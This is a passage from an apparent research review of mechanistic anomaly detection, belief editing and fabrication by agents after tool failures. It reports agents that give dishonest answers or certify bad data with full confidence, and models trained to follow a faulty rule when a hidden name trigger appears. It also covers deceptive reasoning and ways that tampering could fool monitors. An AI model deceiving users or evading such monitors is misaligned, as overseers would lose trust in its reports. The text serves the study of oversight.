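The analyst also needs repeated fault-free runs to measure ordinary variation. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a silently wrong value matched a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, a difference within ordinary variation. An explanation that ignored the fault would therefore look correct by this measure. But the measure covers only the final state of files, bookings and so on, so it misses cases where the agent's only error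 is telling the user something false.

Warnings are also an unreliable way to change what an agent believes. Kraishan told two of the models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, but this had no measurable effect on how often they noticed faults. The findings may differ because Sun and colleagues' models had to judge a single result, while Kraishan's had to notice a problem in the middle of a longer task.

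*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) comes closer to changing the belief alone. In each of its 1,024 test items, the tool returned no usable value. When the tool reported an error, the models never gave a dishonest answer. When it reported success but returned something useless, such as an empty or outdated value, the rate of dishonest answers reached 45.3%. Since the tool failed in both cases, an explanation of the models' honesty has to account for the difference by how they respond to the reported status.

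### Editing what the model believes

Researchers can also train a false belief into a model. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tests a method that trains models on synthetic documents written as if a false statement were true. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the method sometimes implants a genuine belief, but not always. Before this training, the Llama model rated the documents on many subjects as highly likely to be machine-written, yet training on them still changed its beliefs.

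This kind of training complicates the belief test because it changes the weights. If an analyst trained the calculator agent to distrust its calculator, the training might also make it worse at writing expressions. The agent would then succeed less often for a reason unrelated to its new belief, and the analyst would have to derive the 95% figure again.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a training method that could help, because an analyst might be able to switch a belief on or off by editing the prompt, without changing the weights again. The method trains a model on 200 to 500 documents for each fact, and the prompt for each document lists the facts that the document assumes. This worked better than stating the facts to the original model, but the beliefs did not last when someone argued against them in conversation. Beliefs were firmer in models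 trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

Even a precise edit could affect a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* examines two measures of confidence as possible routes to a model's decision not to answer, but some of the effect on that decision did not pass through either measure. An analyst who checked only those two measures after an edit could miss part of what changed.

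Analysts can therefore make both kinds of change, though not yet cleanly. These experiments measured how models respond, but none tested whether a mechanistic explanation's forecast changes by the right amount.

### When the score is misleading

Both tests compare the model's beliefs with its score, so they don't help when the score is misleading. If a thief leaves a perfect-looking fake in ARC's vault, the cameras still show a diamond, and a correct forecast of the images stays the same. In a more ordinary example from *AgentAbstain* (2026), some agents had data that they should have refused to certify. They ran a checking tool that looked only at whether the times lined up, accepted its approval and reported full confidence. An explanation could derive that approval perfectly without showing that the data were bad.

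ARC's 2022 procedure for mechanistic anomaly detection tries to catch such cases by comparing the reasons for good results. It has four steps:

1. Collect clean data in which the diamond stays on camera, and choose a small fraction ε that is larger than the share of these good results that could be due to tampering.
2. Find an explanation of why the model so often predicts that the diamond will stay on camera. This may combine many reasons, and the analyst needn't know which are bad.
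3. Consider every part of the explanation that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the good results.
4. For a new case, ask how much of the good result each of these parts covers, and take the lowest answer. If one of them fails to cover the case, treat the case as suspect.

An explanation with four separate reasons can include tampering even if no example in the data involved any, because tampering still had some chance of happening.

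| Reason the diamond stays on camera | Share of good results |
|---|---|
| The lock holds | 70% |
| An alarm scares the thief away | 29% |
| A watchman catches the thief | 0.8% |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.2% |

If ε is 1%, a part-explanation has to account for at least 99% of the good results, so it can leave out tampering but not the lock or the alarm. When a new case involves tampering, the part-explanation that leaves it out accounts for none of the result, and the procedure flags the case. When the lock holds, every eligible part-explanation accounts for the result, so the procedure doesn't flag the case.

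But a part-explanation can also leave out the watchman, so the procedure raises a false alarm whenever he catches a thief. Lowering ε to 0.5% fixes this, because leaving out the watchman would then lose too much, but lowering it to 0.1% would make the procedure useless, because every eligible part-explanation would have to include tampering. ARC considers these false alarms manageable. Besides a smaller ε, it suggests asking the AI for plans that rely on the usual mix of reasons.

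The procedure also needs a rule about what counts as a part of an explanation. *Finding gliders in the game of life* (Christiano, 2022) points out that any new case has some property that was rare or absent in training, such as its date. If "the lock holds on every day except today" counted as a part, it would account for all the clean data but not for the new case, so every new case would set off the alarm. The parts have to be more like terms in a sum than like hand-picked lists of cases.

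A reader of ARC's proposal worried that deceptive reasoning might be part of the normal explanation. For example, a model might decide in every case whether to tell the truth or betray people, and always choose the truth in training. Christiano replied that a partial explanation could replace this decision with the fixed answer "tell the truth" and still account for the training data. If the model later chose to lie, the partial explanation would not cover its answer, and the procedure would flag it. This works only if an explanation can separate the decision from the rest of the model's reasoning.

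### An honest defence that looks like tampering

A change in circumstances can cause worse false alarms. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in the clean data, but in use a thief breaks in and the AI stops the theft with a new defence. The part-explanation "nobody tried to steal it" accounts for all the clean data but not for the new case, so the procedure flags the defence just as it would flag tampering.

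One commenter thought that this would be typical of the most important uses. For example, a new cancer drug can't cure anyone for the normal reason if there has never been a cure. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but can stay healthy for a different one. To use this distinction, the procedure has to separate the patient's health from everything that led to it.

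ARC's proposed repair uses two sensors. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate and also appears on camera. If the diamond is safe, its presence is a common cause of both readings, whether nobody tried to steal it or the AI stopped a thief. If a thief fools the camera and the plate separately, the readings still agree even though the diamond is gone. The repair is therefore to look for the latest common cause of the two readings.

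A part-explanation must still account for nearly all the agreement between the sensors in the clean data, but it must now also account for each sensor's reading in the new case. The procedure then looks for the part-explanation that meets both requirements while covering as little as possible of the sensors' agreement in the new case.

With an honest defence, the part-explanation has to include the fact that the defence kept the diamond safe, to account for the camera's reading, and the fact that a safe diamond produces both readings, to account for the clean data. Together these facts explain why the camera and the plate agree, so the procedure raises no alarm. When a thief tampers with both sensors, a part-explanation can include the fact that the thief fooled the camera and the fact that the thief fooled the plate, but leave out that these happened together. It then accounts for each reading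 but not for their agreement, so the procedure raises an alarm.

But if both sensors send their readings through one computer, their latest common cause is what that computer reports, not the diamond. A thief who hacked the computer could then produce readings that the procedure accepts as normal. The sensors therefore need to be independent of each other after the point in the causal chain that people care about.

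Christiano works through the idea in the game of life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid. In his example, two sensors are 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, the second would fire 100 steps after the first on 0.0001% of steps. The actual rate is 0.01%, because gliders travel from one sensor to the other.

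Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation between the two sensors and a rarer pattern accounts for the rest. If a part-explanation must cover 99.9%, it can leave out the rarer pattern, so the procedure correctly flags that pattern as something other than a glider. But if the training data contained no "glider guns", arrangements of cells that keep producing gliders, the procedure also flags a glider that came from one. Looking for the latest common cause might fix this, since the glider still passes both sensors wherever it came from. Christiano was not sure this would work. One difficulty is that a correlation is a fact about many cases, and it is unclear what it means for an explanation to cover one in a single case.

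### Experiments where the real reason is known

To judge a detector, researchers need to know which good results happened for bad reasons. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes a benchmark that Roger and colleagues built for this in 2023. The benchmark contains stories and questions about them, and each question has both a true answer and a measurement that can be wrong. Researchers can train on cases where the measurement is known to match the truth, then test how well a classifier finds false measurements among new cases.

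In a related experiment, Johnston and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The topics included arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. The faulty rule sometimes gave the right answer.

The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-type names. They then had to pick out the Bob-type cases among the hardest quarter of questions, which used names the detectors had not seen. Some detectors measured how far the model's activations were from their usual values. Others estimated how much different parts of the network affected the answer. The table gives AUROC scores averaged over the tasks.

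| What the detector used | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, with access to unlabelled test cases | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Activations, compared with the nearest normal cases | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations, compared with the normal average | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Effects of parts of the network, compared with the nearest normal cases | 0.850 | 0.730 |

The results varied greatly by task. On squaring numbers, the average score over all detectors was above 0.96 for both models. On sentiment, it was 0.488 for Mistral and 0.528 for Llama. On city populations, it was 0.909 for Mistral but 0.494 for Llama. Some of the detectors' low scores for Llama on other tasks occurred because the model never learned to treat the two groups of names differently. It had learned to do so for sentiment and populations, so this does not explain the low scores on those two tasks. Combining activations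 with estimates of the parts' effects did not improve the results.

The best detector for Mistral scored 0.926 even on questions where the faulty rule gave the right answer. This is encouraging, because a tampering detector has to work even when the answer looks right. However, it might be responding to the type of name rather than the faulty reasoning. When Johnston and colleagues used more names than the original two, scores fell or stayed the same on every task except modular addition. On that task, Mistral had barely learned to behave differently for the two groups, yet the detectors still averaged 0.878, so they must have been responding partly to something other than a change in how the model answered.

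A detector with a high score can also raise many false alarms when tampering is rare. Suppose a detector's scores for honest and dishonest cases follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.936. To catch 90% of the dishonest cases, it would have to flag about 19% of the honest ones. If 10 cases in 10,000 involved tampering, it would catch nine and raise about 1,900 false alarms. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and evaluations.

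These detectors flag unusual activations and contain no explanation of the model's behaviour, so the experiment does not test ARC's procedure. ARC wants to know whether the model handled an input in an unusual way, which can happen even if the input is ordinary.

ARC has suggested several harder tests. In one, the defender commits to a detection method before an attacker trains a model to misbehave on certain inputs. In another, researchers look for natural cases in which a model can produce the same output for two different reasons. For example, a character in a story might answer a question wrongly because the model lacks the answer or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it. A detector trained on many cases of the first kind would have to recognize the second.

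### What "the normal reason" refers to

By 2026, ARC had made anomaly detection an optional part of its plan. Winer thinks it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking if it worked. But he says he can't begin to explain how it would work, and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. The idea hasn't been stated as a precise conjecture, so nobody can yet prove or refute it. Most of ARC's effort goes into the earlier problem of explaining why models get a low loss.

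Ramana Kumar, commenting on ARC's 2022 proposal, doubted that a mechanistic explanation could capture what people mean by the normal reason, which is that there was a diamond and the cameras were working. The mechanistic explanation describes how the model's circuits turn inputs into predictions. Both account for the clean data, but in a new case one might hold without the other. Kumar imagined circuits that act like a concept of lasting objects throughout training without really being about objects. After a theft, they might predict an undisturbed diamond in their usual way, so the mechanistic explanation would still apply although the diamond was gone.

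Christiano could not think of a concrete example and suspected none existed. He asked what would be happening in the world to make the diamond look undisturbed, and how a single explanation of the circuits could cover both that and the normal case. If the model had simply made a false prediction, developers could train it on the mistake. He also pointed out that an explanation covering both cases does no harm as long as another covers only the clean data, because the procedure uses the least favourable explanation.

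The Fermat primality test, which 561 passes although it isn't prime, shows what Christiano's answer requires. An explanation of why numbers pass that only follows the steps of the test covers both the primes and 561. One that relies on the numbers being prime doesn't cover 561, so the procedure could flag it. But someone would have to use a better test to find out that 561 isn't prime. In the case of the diamond and the thief, Christiano relies on the conjecture that a similar check always exists and that the analyst can find it.

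Kumar also called the approach unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a model that knows the diamond has gone while the usual explanation still applies. But if the model's knowledge affects its prediction, the usual explanation no longer applies, so ARC's definitions seemed to rule out any counterexample. Christiano replied that people could test the approach without settling what a model "knows", by looking for one that carries out a complex plan to tamper with sensors although no explanation distinguishes this from normal behaviour. He also expected experiments on real models to become possible once ARC had solved the concrete problems. His reply answers the objection in principle, but a decisive search would require a precise definition of an explanation, which ARC did not have.

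In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano called the problem of pointing to hidden causes "the main philosophically tangled part" of the plan. He would like to define the presence of a diamond as the property that causes certain patterns in what people observe. A reader replied that a mechanism labelled "diamond" might respond to diamonds, to pictures of them, to the habits of whoever labelled the data, or to something that happened to accompany diamonds in training. The reader had also tested, in a small experiment, probes that detect whether one mathematical statement implies another. The probes worked well on one way of writing the statements but did little better than chance on others with the same meaning.

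Using several sensors would rule out some of these possibilities. A picture of a diamond could produce the expected camera image but would not press down on the plate. A piece of glass with the same shape and weight might pass both tests, so the analyst would also need a measurement that distinguishes glass from diamond, and a reason to trust the instrument that made it.
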